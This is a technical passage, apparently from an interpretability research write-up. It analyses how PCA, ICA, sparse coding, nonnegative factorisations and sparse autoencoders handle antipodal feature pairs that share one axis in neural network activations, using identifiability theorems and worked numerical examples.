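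Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes training more likely to use reinforcing interference. Filtering requires each stored feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Projecting correlated features onto m shared directions requires a total of only m. For two features in one dimension, the totals are 2 for the antipodal pair and 1 for the shared direction. In the word models, related words clustered at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

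### Changing the loss

The argument for opposite directions also assumes a loss that penalizes false readings. Suppose instead that the loss counts only the features that are present. For one active feature and a linear readout, L₁ becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)².

The interference term is gone, and any set of directions of length 1 has zero loss. With two features in one dimension, [1, 1] and [1, −1] now have the same expected error of 2c, because when both features are on, the first returns 2 for each feature and the second returns 0. Opposite directions no longer have an advantage, and the ReLU is no longer needed to make sharing a dimension worthwhile.

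This loss requires much less than ordinary reconstruction. With W = [1, 1], the outputs are the same whichever feature is on. In two dimensions the outputs are more useful, because an active feature's direction has a larger dot product with itself than with any other unit vector. Choosing the largest output would therefore identify a single active feature, however many features share the plane. But that choice is nonlinear, and a later layer that used all the outputs directly would receive nonzero values for many inactive features.

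A milder change to the model preserves sharing but not necessarily antipodal pairs. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and co-workers with a quadratic objective and independent features shifted to have mean zero. Whether features can share dimensions in this model depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis exceeds 3, but below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is on with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise off has a kurtosis of 8.1, and the value stays above 3 as long as p is below about 0.21. Sparsity therefore favours sharing here too, but the quadratic objective tends to put many features into one large overlapping block where the ReLU model would form small separate groups such as antipodal pairs.

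## What PCA and ICA recover from a shared axis

The ReLU readout requires the axis u, which a researcher studying a trained network usually has to estimate from samples of h. PCA and ICA both estimate u, and each returns a single axis for an antipodal pair of features.

### PCA on the running example

PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. It subtracts the mean of h and computes the covariance matrix

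C = E[(h − E[h])(h − E[h])ᵀ].

The variance of the data along a unit vector w is wᵀCw. The first principal component is the w with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

In the running example, h = su and s has mean zero. In the independent version, s² is 1 on 18% of inputs, so C = 0.18 uuᵀ (the factor is 0.20 in the exclusive version). Then u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.18, and every direction perpendicular to u has eigenvalue 0. PCA therefore finds one component, however many neurons the layer has. The sign of that component is arbitrary because wᵀCw has the same value for w and −w.

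The covariance matrix doesn't show that the two directions are opposite. Independent features with variances σ₁² and σ₂² contribute

σ₁² uuᵀ + σ₂² (−u)(−u)ᵀ = (σ₁² + σ₂²) uuᵀ,

which is what they would contribute if both pointed along u. A single Gaussian variable with variance 0.18 would give the same matrix too. PCA uses only C, so its output is the same in all three cases.

PCA can also fail to find the axis. Suppose a third independent feature, with direction v perpendicular to u, is on with probability 0.1 and has magnitude √2. Its variance is 0.18, the same as that of s, so every direction in the plane of u and v has the same variance. PCA may then return u and v, or two directions at 45° to them that mix the third feature with the pair.

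### ICA on the running example

ICA breaks such ties by using more than the covariance. It models the activations as h = Az + μ, where the entries of z are mutually independent sources, the columns of A are their directions and μ is a constant offset. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the method through the central limit theorem. Loosely, a sum of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a projection w · h should be furthest from Gaussian when it equals a single source.

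A common version of the procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of h.
2. Whiten the data, meaning rescale them along their principal components until every direction has variance 1. Directions with no variance are dropped.
3. Search for the directions in which the projection is furthest from Gaussian.

The last step needs a measure of distance from a Gaussian, known as a contrast function. One choice is the size of the excess kurtosis,

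kurt(y) = E[(y − E[y])⁴] / Var(y)² − 3,

which is 0 for a Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows why this works. If the sources have variance 1 and the weights wⱼ satisfy Σ wⱼ² = 1, then

kurt(Σ wⱼzⱼ) = Σ wⱼ⁴ kurt(zⱼ).

The fourth powers of the weights add up to less than 1 unless one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. A mixture of sources therefore always has a smaller excess kurtosis, in absolute value, than the most non-Gaussian source has alone.

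For the pair, s takes the values +1, 0 and −1 with probabilities 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. Its mean is 0. E[s²] and E[s⁴] are both 0.18, so its excess kurtosis is 0.18/0.18² − 3, or about 2.56. Its skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation, is 0 because +1 and −1 are equally likely.

| Variable | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
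| f₁ alone | 0.09 | 2.67 | 5.11 |
| s, independent features | 0.18 | 0 | 2.56 |
| s, exclusive features | 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 |

With the third feature included, a projection at angle θ from u has an excess kurtosis of 2.56 cos⁴θ + 5.11 sin⁴θ. This peaks at 0° and 90° and is only 1.92 at 45°. ICA therefore finds the axes u and v, which PCA could not, but it returns only two components for the three features.

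In the independent version, the excess kurtosis of s is exactly half that of f₁, because s is an equal mixture of two independent features. By ICA's criterion, f₁ would be a better component than s, but no direction gives f₁ because every projection of the pair's activation is a multiple of s. If the pair is the only thing in the layer, whitening leaves a single dimension, so there are no other directions to search. ICA returns s divided by its standard deviation, with values 2.36, 0 and −2.36, or its negative.

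A contrast function can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shared axis. Forré uses a three-valued variable to show that zero excess kurtosis doesn't imply that a variable is Gaussian. In the running example, s has zero excess kurtosis at p ≈ 0.21, where it is +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each. Kurtosis would then have no peak at u, although a different contrast could still have one.

### Why the contrast does not fix the sign

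Kurtosis is the same for y and −y because taking the fourth power removes the sign. Its peaks therefore come in opposite pairs, w and −w, of equal height. The same is true of any contrast that averages an even function G, where G(−y) = G(y), such as G(y) = |y|.

Other versions of ICA maximize a likelihood instead. With one row wⱼ of the unmixing matrix W for each source, and an assumed density pⱼ for that source, the objective in Forré is

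log |det W| + Σⱼ E[log pⱼ(wⱼ · h)].

Reversing wⱼ leaves the first term unchanged, and it leaves the second unchanged if pⱼ is symmetric about zero.

Skewness changes sign when y does, so it could orient the third feature, which has a skewness of 2.67. No statistic of s, including skewness, can orient s in the running example, because s and −s have exactly the same distribution.

### Sign ambiguity and merging

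Sign ambiguity affects each source individually, even one that has an axis to itself. A source z with direction a contributes az to the activations, and az = (−a)(−z), so no method can distinguish z from −z using the activations alone. A convention resolves the ambiguity, such as reversing each component whose skewness is negative.

Merging concerns two sources with proportional directions. If the first direction is λ times the second, Forré writes their joint contribution as

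λa z₁ + a z₂ = a(λz₁ + z₂),

so one source, λz₁ + z₂, can replace both. The antipodal pair is the case λ = −1, where uf₁ + (−u)f₂ = u(f₁ − f₂). Reversing the sign of this component gives f₂ − f₁, which is still a mixture of the two features. Merging doesn't require opposite directions, either: two features that both point along u merge into f₁ + f₂.

If a component s is known to merge an antipodal pair, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) separate the two features. The sign ambiguity is then harmless, because −s gives the same two outputs in the other order. But ICA doesn't identify which components are merged pairs. Negative values don't identify them either, because subtracting the mean produces negative values for ordinary features too. The third feature's standardized component is 3 when the feature is on and −0.33 when it is off, so splitting it by sign would create a spurious feature that is active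 on 90% of inputs. Adding the mean back prevents this mistake if the component has the right sign.

Researchers also confuse the two failures when they score a method. Shi and colleagues define identifying feature directions as recovering them up to permutation, sign and scale. This is sensible when each feature has its own axis, but for an antipodal pair it makes u a correct answer for both features. A method that finds only one component could then get a full recovery score if the score uses the absolute value of the cosine. A fair test must require a separate component for each feature.

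### The identifiability theorem

Whether a better algorithm could separate the pair depends on identifiability. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a class of models identifiable if any two models that produce the same data distribution are equivalent up to stated ambiguities. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. More data and better optimization don't help when a model isn't identifiable.

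The best-known theorem covers the square case, with as many sources as dimensions. Forré credits it to Comon (1994) and states three conditions:

- The mixing matrix A is invertible.
- The sources are mutually independent, and none is constant.
- At most one source is Gaussian.

If the data have mixing matrix A and at most one source is Gaussian, any other description of the data with an invertible matrix and independent, non-constant sources has the matrix APΛ, where P reorders the columns and Λ rescales them. If all sources have mean 0 and variance 1, the diagonal entries of Λ are +1 or −1, so only the order and signs are undetermined. The Gaussian condition is necessary because two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance remain independent and Gaussian under any rotation.

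An antipodal pair in a layer with two neurons has the matrix [u, −u], which isn't invertible because its columns are multiples of each other. No layer with more features than dimensions has an invertible matrix, so this alone is a weak objection. But Forré also proves a theorem that allows more sources than dimensions, along with Gaussian noise that is independent of the sources. The theorem requires the sources to be mutually independent and non-Gaussian, and the columns of A to be nonzero and pairwise non-proportional. An antipodal pair violates the last condition, since u and −u are proportional. When all the conditions hold, the data distribution determines the number of sources and their directions, up to order and scale, including sign.

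Three features with directions 120° apart in a plane meet the condition on the columns. If they are independent, the exact distribution of the two neurons' activations determines all three directions, even though two dimensions are too few to read out all three values linearly. An antipodal pair in the same plane fails the condition. Identification therefore fails because of the shared axis, not because there are too few dimensions.

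Allowing extra sources doesn't change this. One source s on u gives the same distribution of h as two sources f₁ and f₂ on u and −u. When f₁ and f₂ are independent, both descriptions satisfy the independence assumption. Forré therefore merges proportional columns before applying the theorem.

Even an algorithm that had to place two sources on the axis would have a choice to make, because

f₁ − f₂ = f₁ + (1 − f₂) − 1.

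The variable 1 − f₂ is 1 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Two features that both point along u, one rare and one common, therefore also fit the activations, with a constant offset of −u. Assuming that features are usually absent favours the antipodal description, but assuming only that they are independent does not.

### Nearly opposite directions

Trained directions are rarely exact opposites. For example, one learned pair that Bal reported had a cosine of −0.9998. Its directions w₁ and w₂ are not proportional, so the theorem applies again, and the exact distribution of h determines both directions. "Both on" also no longer coincides with "both off", though the difference is small because w₁ + w₂ has length 0.02.

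PCA now finds two components, each of which mixes the two features. The first lies along w₁ − w₂ and returns a multiple of f₁ − f₂. The second lies along w₁ + w₂ and returns a multiple of f₁ + f₂, which can't be recovered from an exactly antipodal pair. The table gives the variance of each component for independent features with p = 0.1. The last column gives the factor by which noise grows when a linear readout exactly separates the two features, assuming the noise is equally strong in every direction.

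| Cosine between w₁ and w₂ | Variance along w₁ − w₂ | Variance along w₁ + w₂ | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.171 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| −0.9998 | 0.180 | 0.000018 | 50 |
| −1 | 0.180 | 0 | no such readout |

At a cosine of −0.9998, the second component has 0.01% of the variance. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that practitioners often reduce the dimension with PCA before running ICA. If that step drops low-variance components, it would merge this pair before ICA starts.

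Keeping the second component doesn't help much when there is noise. To read f₁ without interference from f₂, a linear readout has to use the direction perpendicular to w₂, and w₁ extends only 0.02 along it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimate of f₁, half the feature's magnitude. Treating the pair as exactly opposite and applying two ReLUs gives an error of about 0.01 when one feature is on, and fails only when both are. Forré's theorem covers Gaussian noise, so the directions are still identifiable. But it concerns the exact distribution of h and doesn't give the number of samples needed to estimate nearly opposite directions.

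### Features that are not independent

Mutually exclusive features violate another of ICA's assumptions, independence. This matters less if each feature has its own direction. If the two features in the exclusive version with p = 0.1 lie on perpendicular axes instead, the excess kurtosis of a projection still peaks exactly at f₁ and f₂. An algorithm that requires uncorrelated components can't return both, since their correlation is −1/9. If it returns f₁ first, its second component is proportional to f₂ + f₁/9, which is mostly f₂.

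Mutually exclusive features on a shared axis merge into a single component s, just as independent ones do. Because exclusive features f₁ and f₂ depend on each other, they don't qualify as ICA sources. If s is independent of the rest of the layer, it is the only description of the pair that satisfies ICA's assumptions.

Even when the features are independent, the readouts ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) are dependent because they are never both positive. Their correlation is about −0.10. A search for independent outputs among nonlinear functions of h would therefore work against these readouts, even though they give the correct split. More generally, independence alone doesn't identify the sources when the unmixing can be nonlinear, because nonlinear mixtures of the true sources can themselves be independent. Gresele and colleagues review constructions of such mixtures.

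### Signed sparse coding

Sparse coding replaces independence with a preference for few active components. It represents each h as a combination Σ aⱼdⱼ of learned directions dⱼ, known as atoms, with most coefficients aⱼ equal to zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard a probabilistic version of it as close to ICA, the real differences being that it includes noise and allows more components than dimensions. A typical objective is

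‖h − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |aⱼ|,

where λ sets the price of using a coefficient. In the signed version, coefficients may be negative.

The penalty |aⱼ| is an even function, so, like an even contrast in ICA, it does not distinguish u from −u. Atom u with coefficient −1 reconstructs the same vector as atom −u with coefficient +1 and incurs the same penalty. Adding −u to a dictionary that already contains u therefore improves neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, and it uses an atom that could represent another direction.

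Supplying both atoms doesn't recover the features either. When only the first feature is on, the coefficients must satisfy a₁ − a₂ = 1. The correct answer, (1, 0), has an L1 norm of 1, but so do (0, −1) and (0.5, −0.5). When both features are on, h is zero and the answer with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 0).

The guarantees of compressed sensing don't cover the antipodal pairs that produce these ties. Shi and colleagues review results in which sparse optimization exactly recovers every sufficiently sparse vector of feature values, including signed ones, from far fewer dimensions than features. Those results assume that the directions are known and satisfy restricted isometry, which roughly requires small sets of directions to be close to perpendicular. A matrix with columns u and −u can't satisfy this condition for sets of two, because the columns add up to zero. The ties depend on negative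 coefficients, however. If the code must be nonnegative, only (1, 0) has the lowest sparsity penalty when the first feature is on alone.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Bilinear autoencoders merge the two features more completely. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) designed them in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* to capture features that occupy curved or multi-dimensional regions of activation space. Each latent is a quadratic function of the activation vector x, and the decoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ instead of x. This matrix contains every product of two entries of x. Since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ, the model has the same target for x and −x.

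The simplest quadratic latent squares a projection, while a standard sparse autoencoder applies a ReLU to it:

z = (w · x)², compared with z = ReLU(w · x).

With w = u, the squared latent is s², which equals 1 whether only the first feature is on or only the second is. PCA and ICA return s or −s, which two ReLUs can split afterwards, but no later step can split s² because squaring removes the sign. The absolute-value readout in the suppression experiment of Samanta and colleagues had the same defect.

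Dooms and colleagues present this symmetry as an advantage. They describe the bilinear model as the natural choice for antipodal superposition, where they say ±w encodes a single concept and a standard sparse autoencoder wastes two latents on one direction. That is reasonable if the axis carries one concept whose sign doesn't matter, but not if it carries two separate features, such as the cat and the car.

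The symmetry applies to the whole activation vector, though, so signs relative to other parts of x can survive. Suppose x also contains a constant offset of length 1 along a direction v perpendicular to u. The products in xxᵀ then include (v · x)(u · x), which equals s. Dooms and colleagues also train composite latents, which add and subtract several squared projections, and one of these can compute that product:

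(v · x)(u · x) = ¼[((u + v) · x)² − ((u − v) · x)²].

Such a latent is positive for the first feature and negative for the second. A bilinear autoencoder could therefore return the signed value s if the activations contain a suitable reference direction. PCA and ICA also return only s, but they don't need a reference direction.

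## Separating the pair with nonnegative coefficients

PCA, ICA and signed sparse coding can reconstruct an antipodal pair from one atom u because its coefficient can be negative. If coefficients must be at least zero, u only covers the half of the axis where s is positive. In the running example, the best nonnegative coefficient for an input that contains only the second feature is 0. That leaves an error of 1 on 9% of inputs, which is half the variance of s. The code therefore needs a second atom on the other side of the origin:

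su = a·u + b·(−u), with s = a − b, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

### The amount that cancels

Nonnegativity gives each feature its own atom, but any decoding of s is still ambiguous. The codes (a, b) and (a + c, b + c) give the same reconstruction for any positive c. For example, if s = 1, the codes (1, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (8, 7) all fit perfectly.

A sparsity penalty on the sum of the coefficients makes the solution unique. The sum is |s| + 2c, where c is now the smaller of the two coefficients, so it is lowest at c = 0. The code is then (ReLU(s), ReLU(−s)), the same as the ReLU readout. Choosing c = 0 means assuming that the two features never occur together. This is sometimes false in the independent version of the running example. There, the true values add up to 0.20 on average and the code with c = 0 adds up to 0.18, so the true values incur a higher penalty than the wrong estimate.

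Four methods use nonnegative coefficients, but they differ in what they require of the dictionary, the matrix whose columns are the atoms.

| Method | Dictionary | Coefficients | Result on the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative ICA | any signs, linearly independent columns | nonnegative and independent | one component, s or −s |
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) | nonnegative | nonnegative | never both u and −u |
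| Semi-nonnegative factorisation (semi-NMF) | any signs | nonnegative | u and −u, with c undetermined |
| Nonnegative sparse coding, free dictionary | any signs, unit length | nonnegative and penalised | u and −u, with c = 0 |

### Nonnegative ICA

Nonnegative ICA is ordinary ICA with the added assumption that no source is ever negative. Plumbley introduced the original method, which Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017) review in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*. The method whitens the data without removing the mean, then searches for a rotation that makes every output nonnegative.

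Plumbley's theorem explains why this works. Suppose the sources are independent, nonnegative, scaled to variance 1 and "well-grounded", which means that

P(zᵢ < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0.

Rotating these sources then gives only nonnegative outputs if and only if the rotation just reorders them. The well-grounded condition rules out sources that stay above some positive floor. If two sources always lay between 5 and 8, a slight rotation would mix them and still give positive outputs. If a source can come arbitrarily close to zero, subtracting even a little of another source from it can make the output negative. Features that are zero when absent meet the condition as long as they are sometimes absent.

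The theorem also removes the sign ambiguity, as *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* points out. The third feature from the previous section, which has its own axis v, takes the value 0 or 3.33 after this kind of whitening. Reversing its sign would give 0 or −3.33, so only one orientation keeps the coefficients nonnegative.

None of this separates an antipodal pair. Pehlevan and colleagues assume at least as many mixtures as sources and a mixing matrix of full rank, but [u, −u] has rank 1 however many neurons the layer has. Whitening the pair leaves one dimension, in which the only "rotations" are multiplication by 1 and by −1. Plumbley's cost function measures how badly each one fails:

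J = Σᵢ E[min(0, yᵢ)²].

Here y is either the whitened s, which takes the values 2.36, 0 and −2.36, or its negative. Either sign gives J = 0.09 × 2.36² = 0.5. *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* (Oja and Plumbley, 2004) proves that a gradient search on this cost finds nonnegative, well-grounded sources. But s isn't such a source, and no search can bring its cost to zero.

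The pair can also interfere with the recovery of other features. With the third feature included, J is 0.5 when the outputs lie along u and v, but 0.45 when they lie at 45° to both. At that angle the third feature contributes positively to both outputs, so it keeps both above zero whenever it is on. Every rotation between about 35° and 55° gives the same minimum. Minimising J therefore mixes the third feature with the pair, whereas ordinary ICA with kurtosis found both axes.

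Pehlevan and colleagues replace the rotation with a different optimisation, nonnegative similarity matching. It chooses nonnegative output vectors y whose dot products match those of the whitened activations as closely as possible, over all pairs of inputs t and t′:

minimise Σ (h_t · h_t′ − y_t · y_t′)², with y ≥ 0.

This objective can split the pair if it has two outputs. Two inputs on the same side of the axis have a dot product of 5.56, and two on opposite sides have −5.56. Two nonnegative vectors cannot have a negative dot product, so the closest match to −5.56 is 0. The outputs (2.36, 0) for the first feature and (0, 2.36) for the second match every pair of inputs as closely as possible. These are the two ReLU readouts, up to scale. Pehlevan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because there are more sources than mixtures. Adding other features can change the optimum, since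 they add to the dot products between inputs on opposite sides of the axis.

### Nonnegative matrix factorisation

NMF puts the data points in the columns of a matrix and approximates that matrix by WH, where W holds the atoms and H the coefficients. Hoyer explains in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* that PCA and ICA don't restrict the signs of the entries in W or H, while NMF requires every entry to be nonnegative. Components can then only be added together, which suits data such as images made of parts.

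NMF can't have both u and −u as atoms, because W must be nonnegative and −u has a negative entry wherever u has a positive one. For example, if the axis is u = (0.6, 0.8), inputs with only the second feature have activations (−0.6, −0.8). The closest vector that NMF can produce is zero, so the second feature is lost. Hoyer's extension lets the user set how sparse W or H should be, but both stay nonnegative, so it doesn't help here.

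Hoyer also describes an experiment that avoids the restriction by changing the data. It splits filtered image patches into two channels, "ON" for positive contrast and "OFF" for negative contrast, and applies NMF to both together. In the running example, this turns s into the pair (ReLU(s), ReLU(−s)). The preprocessing separates the features before NMF is applied, so NMF only has to keep them separate.

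The same trick works on an axis that runs through several neurons, as long as there are no other features. With u = (0.6, −0.8), the four channels, two ON and then two OFF, are (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) for the first feature and (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) for the second. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) reviews the result that a two-component factorisation is unique, up to order and scale, if and only if each component has a positive entry where the other has a zero, in both W and H. The channels meet this condition for W, and inputs with only one feature on meet it for H. The two atoms no longer cancel, so there is no free c either.

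This method fails when other features are active too, because the channels of the combined activation don't equal the sum of the features' channels. Suppose a third feature has direction (0.8, 0.6). Together with the first, it gives the activation (1.4, −0.2), whose channels are (1.4, 0, 0, 0.2). Adding the two features' channels would give (1.4, 0.6, 0, 0.8). The split omits the 0.6 that cancelled in the second neuron, so the data no longer have the additive form that NMF assumes.

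### Semi-nonnegative factorisation

Semi-NMF keeps NMF's nonnegativity constraint on the coefficients but drops it for the atoms, so the atoms u and −u fit the running example exactly.

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, work out how many atoms an exact fit needs in general. Any factorisation AB of the data becomes a semi-NMF with twice as many atoms by splitting B into its positive part B₊ and negative part B₋:

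AB = A(B₊ − B₋) = [A, −A] · [B₊; B₋],

where the semicolon means that B₊ is stacked on B₋. This is the split of s into a and b, applied to every axis at once. But doubling is usually more than necessary. Gillis and Kumar prove that data of rank r never need more than r + 1 atoms. They need only r if all nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, meaning that some vector z has a positive dot product with each of them. No such z exists for an antipodal pair, because z · u and z · (−u) have opposite signs.

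On a single axis, r + 1 is 2, so the extra atom must be −u. With more axes, the atoms can fit the data exactly without forming opposite pairs. For example, the three atoms u₁, u₂ and w = −(u₁ + u₂)/√2 are enough to fit two perpendicular pairs, ±u₁ and ±u₂. Two of the four features, −u₁ and −u₂, then have no atom of their own and are reconstructed from the other atoms, with −u₁ = u₂ + √2·w.

Semi-NMF also leaves c free. Gillis and Kumar give an algorithm that alternates between improving the atoms and the coefficients. If it starts from u and −u with coefficients (a + 0.2, b + 0.2), the error is already zero and neither step changes anything. A separate construction in their proof of the r + 1 result returns (ReLU(s), ReLU(−s)) on a single axis, but that answer scores no better on the factorisation objective than the alternatives.

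The free c is a serious problem when there are too few atoms. Gillis and Kumar consider the three data points (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which could be an antipodal pair and a third feature on a perpendicular axis. They show that there is no best semi-NMF with two atoms. The atoms (1, δ) and (−1, δ) fit the pair with a small error, and using both with coefficient 1/(2δ) gives the third point exactly. With δ = 0.01, both coefficients are 50. Shrinking δ always reduces the error, and the coefficients grow without limit. The third feature is now represented by large coefficients on both atoms, which almost cancel, so a large coefficient on u no longer means that the first feature is present.

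### Nonnegative sparse coding

Penalising the coefficients prevents this. Nonnegative sparse coding with a free dictionary minimises

‖h − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, with aⱼ ≥ 0 and ‖dⱼ‖ = 1.

The atoms need a fixed length because longer atoms with smaller coefficients would otherwise give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) defines sparse autoencoders with essentially this formulation, using a general sparsity term.

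For the atoms u and −u, the best coefficients are

a = ReLU(s − λ/2) and b = ReLU(−s − λ/2).

So the solution is again two ReLUs, now with a small negative bias. At λ = 0.1, a feature with value 1 gets a coefficient of 0.95, and a feature with value below 0.05 gets 0. The penalty removes the free c but slightly shrinks the coefficients.

The table compares the average value of the objective for the running example at λ = 0.1, in the independent version.

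| Dictionary | Signed coefficients | Nonnegative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.018 | 0.099 |
| u and −u | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The second atom reduces the training objective by more than four fifths when coefficients must be nonnegative, but not at all when they can be signed. Training with nonnegative coefficients therefore favors learning it if the dictionary has room. The penalty also discourages the three-atom solution for two perpendicular pairs, because reconstructing −u₁ exactly from u₂ and w takes coefficients that add up to 2.41, while an atom −u₁ would need a coefficient of only 1.

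Opposite atoms violate not only restricted isometry but also low mutual coherence, another uniqueness condition listed in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, so u and −u give it the highest possible value, 1. Taking the absolute value makes sense for signed codes, but u and −u aren't interchangeable in a nonnegative code. For this pair, the penalised nonnegative coefficients are unique even though the general guarantee fails.

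### Centring moves the zero point

All of these methods depend on where zero is. Subtracting the mean activation, a routine first step in PCA and ICA, moves the zero point. Pehlevan and colleagues warn that nonnegative ICA can't use its nonnegativity constraint after the mean has been subtracted.

The problem doesn't show up in the running example because both features are equally common and s already has mean zero. Suppose instead that the first and second features are on independently, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1.

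| s | Probability | s after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.66 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 0.07 | −1.2 |

The mean of s is 0.2. Centring subtracts this mean, which makes ReLU(−s) positive on 73% of inputs, although the second feature is on in only 10%. Most of these positive readings are 0.2, so a threshold could remove them, but the readings when a feature is on are also off by 0.2.

Centring also makes a feature with its own axis two-sided, as it did with the third feature in ICA, so a nonnegative code needs one atom for the feature's presence and an opposite one for its absence. By the theorem of Gillis and Kumar, data can do without an extra atom only if some vector z has a positive dot product with every nonzero data point. The average dot product would then be positive too, but centred data average to zero, so they always need the extra atom.

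Centring is also common before researchers train sparse autoencoders. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, subtracts the mean activation and rescales the result. This need not prevent separation of the pair, because a model can learn an offset that restores the original zero, and a sparsity penalty favours such an offset. When λ is small and the fit is nearly exact, an offset r on a single axis gives a penalty of about λ·E|s − r|. This is lowest when r is the median of s, which is 0 in the table above. The penalty there is 0.34λ, compared with 0.432λ if zero stays at the mean.

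*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a threshold for optimal nonnegative codes with a small penalty. A variable that is active less than half the time gets one latent, and one that is active more often gets two with opposite directions. The median gives an intuition for this threshold, because a feature that is absent more than half the time has a median of 0. If a feature is instead active 80% of the time, with magnitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, its median is 0.375. The code with the lowest penalty then puts zero at 0.375 and uses one atom for larger values and the opposite atom for smaller ones.

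### Cones without extreme rays

Nonnegative combinations of a set of atoms form a cone, and some methods use its shape to find the atoms. Gillis and Rajkó review separability, the condition that makes this possible. Applied to the coefficients, it requires that each atom has an input on which only that atom is active, so that the input lies exactly along the atom. If the atoms are also linearly independent, they are the extreme rays, or outermost edges, of the cone of the data, and a search for those edges finds them all.

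More precisely, a ray is extreme if no point on it is the sum of two points of the cone that aren't both on the ray. The running example satisfies separability, since each feature is sometimes on alone. But the cone of u and −u is the whole line, and

u = 2u + (−u),

where −u isn't on the ray through u. So that ray isn't extreme, and by the same argument neither is the ray through −u.

A search for extreme rays would miss other features as well as the antipodal pair. If a third feature has direction v, the cone becomes a half-plane, which contains both v + u and v − u. Since v = ½(v + u) + ½(v − u), the ray through v isn't extreme either. The same calculation works for any other direction in the cone, so a cone that contains a whole line has no extreme rays.

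Gillis and Rajkó use a common simplification: they divide each data vector by the sum of its entries, which turns the cone into a flat shape whose corners are the atoms. This is harmless for nonnegative data, but it merges an antipodal pair before the search for atoms begins. For example, u = (0.6, 0.8) has sum 1.4 and −u has sum −1.4, so both become (0.43, 0.57).

When w₁ and w₂ are nearly but not exactly opposite, their cone has extreme rays in principle, but noise removes them in practice. At a cosine of −0.9998, the cone is a wedge about 1° short of a half-plane, and its two edges are the correct directions. But most inputs contain neither feature, so their activations lie near the origin, where even slight noise can push them in any direction. The cone of the noisy data is then the whole plane, which has no edges.

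Researchers can test for the problem before choosing a method. Gillis and Kumar show that a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, can check whether some z has a positive dot product with every nonzero data point. If no such z exists, the cone contains a line. That doesn't prove that the layer has an antipodal pair, because three directions 120° apart also fail the test. They add up to zero, and their cone is the whole plane. If the line does come from a single pair, projecting the data onto the directions perpendicular to it makes the ray through v extreme again.

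## ReLU sparse autoencoders on known antipodal pairs

Nonnegative sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that step with an encoder, usually a linear map followed by a ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error between h and ĥ, plus a penalty λ Σ zⱼ on the latents. The columns of W_dec are the atoms, each with length 1. For an antipodal pair on its own, two latents are enough:

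- z₁ = ReLU(u · h − θ), with atom u
- z₂ = ReLU(−u · h − θ), with atom −u

With θ = λ/2, these coefficients minimise the sparse coding objective, so an encoder can replace the optimisation for this pair without changing the result.

As in the toy autoencoder, the threshold also filters out small interference, and a larger encoder weight can partly offset the shrinkage. For example, if a third feature alone adds 0.2 along u, ReLU(1.25 u · h − 0.25) outputs 0. When only the first feature is active, the output is 1 for a value of 1, but only 0.375 for a value of 0.5.

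The SAE's loss compares activations, not feature values, so it does not penalize the SAE for misreading both features when they are both on and cancel out.

### One latent and a decoder bias

Without a decoder bias, one ReLU latent with atom u can't reconstruct the second feature, whatever the encoder does, because the latent's coefficient can't be negative. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, trains SAEs without this bias.

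A decoder bias of −u lets one latent represent both u and −u. The encoder becomes z = ReLU(u · h + 1), and the reconstruction is zu − u.

| Input | s | One latent, bias −u | Reconstruction | Two latents, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second only | −1 | 0 | −u | (0, 1) |
| neither or both | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| first only | 1 | 2 | u | (1, 0) |

Every reconstruction is exact, but the latent now fires when both features are absent. In the independent version of the running example, it is active on 91% of inputs and averages 1. The activations in the two-latent code sum to 0.18 on average, so the single latent's penalty is more than five times as large when λ is small.

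An SAE with only one latent available for the pair would do better with a smaller bias. At λ = 0.1, the average objective is 0.099 with no bias, 0.098 with a bias of −u, and 0.075 with the best bias, about −0.49u. With the best bias, the latent has a value of 0.44 on empty inputs, and the SAE reconstructs the second feature at about half its true size. With two latents, the objective falls to 0.018.

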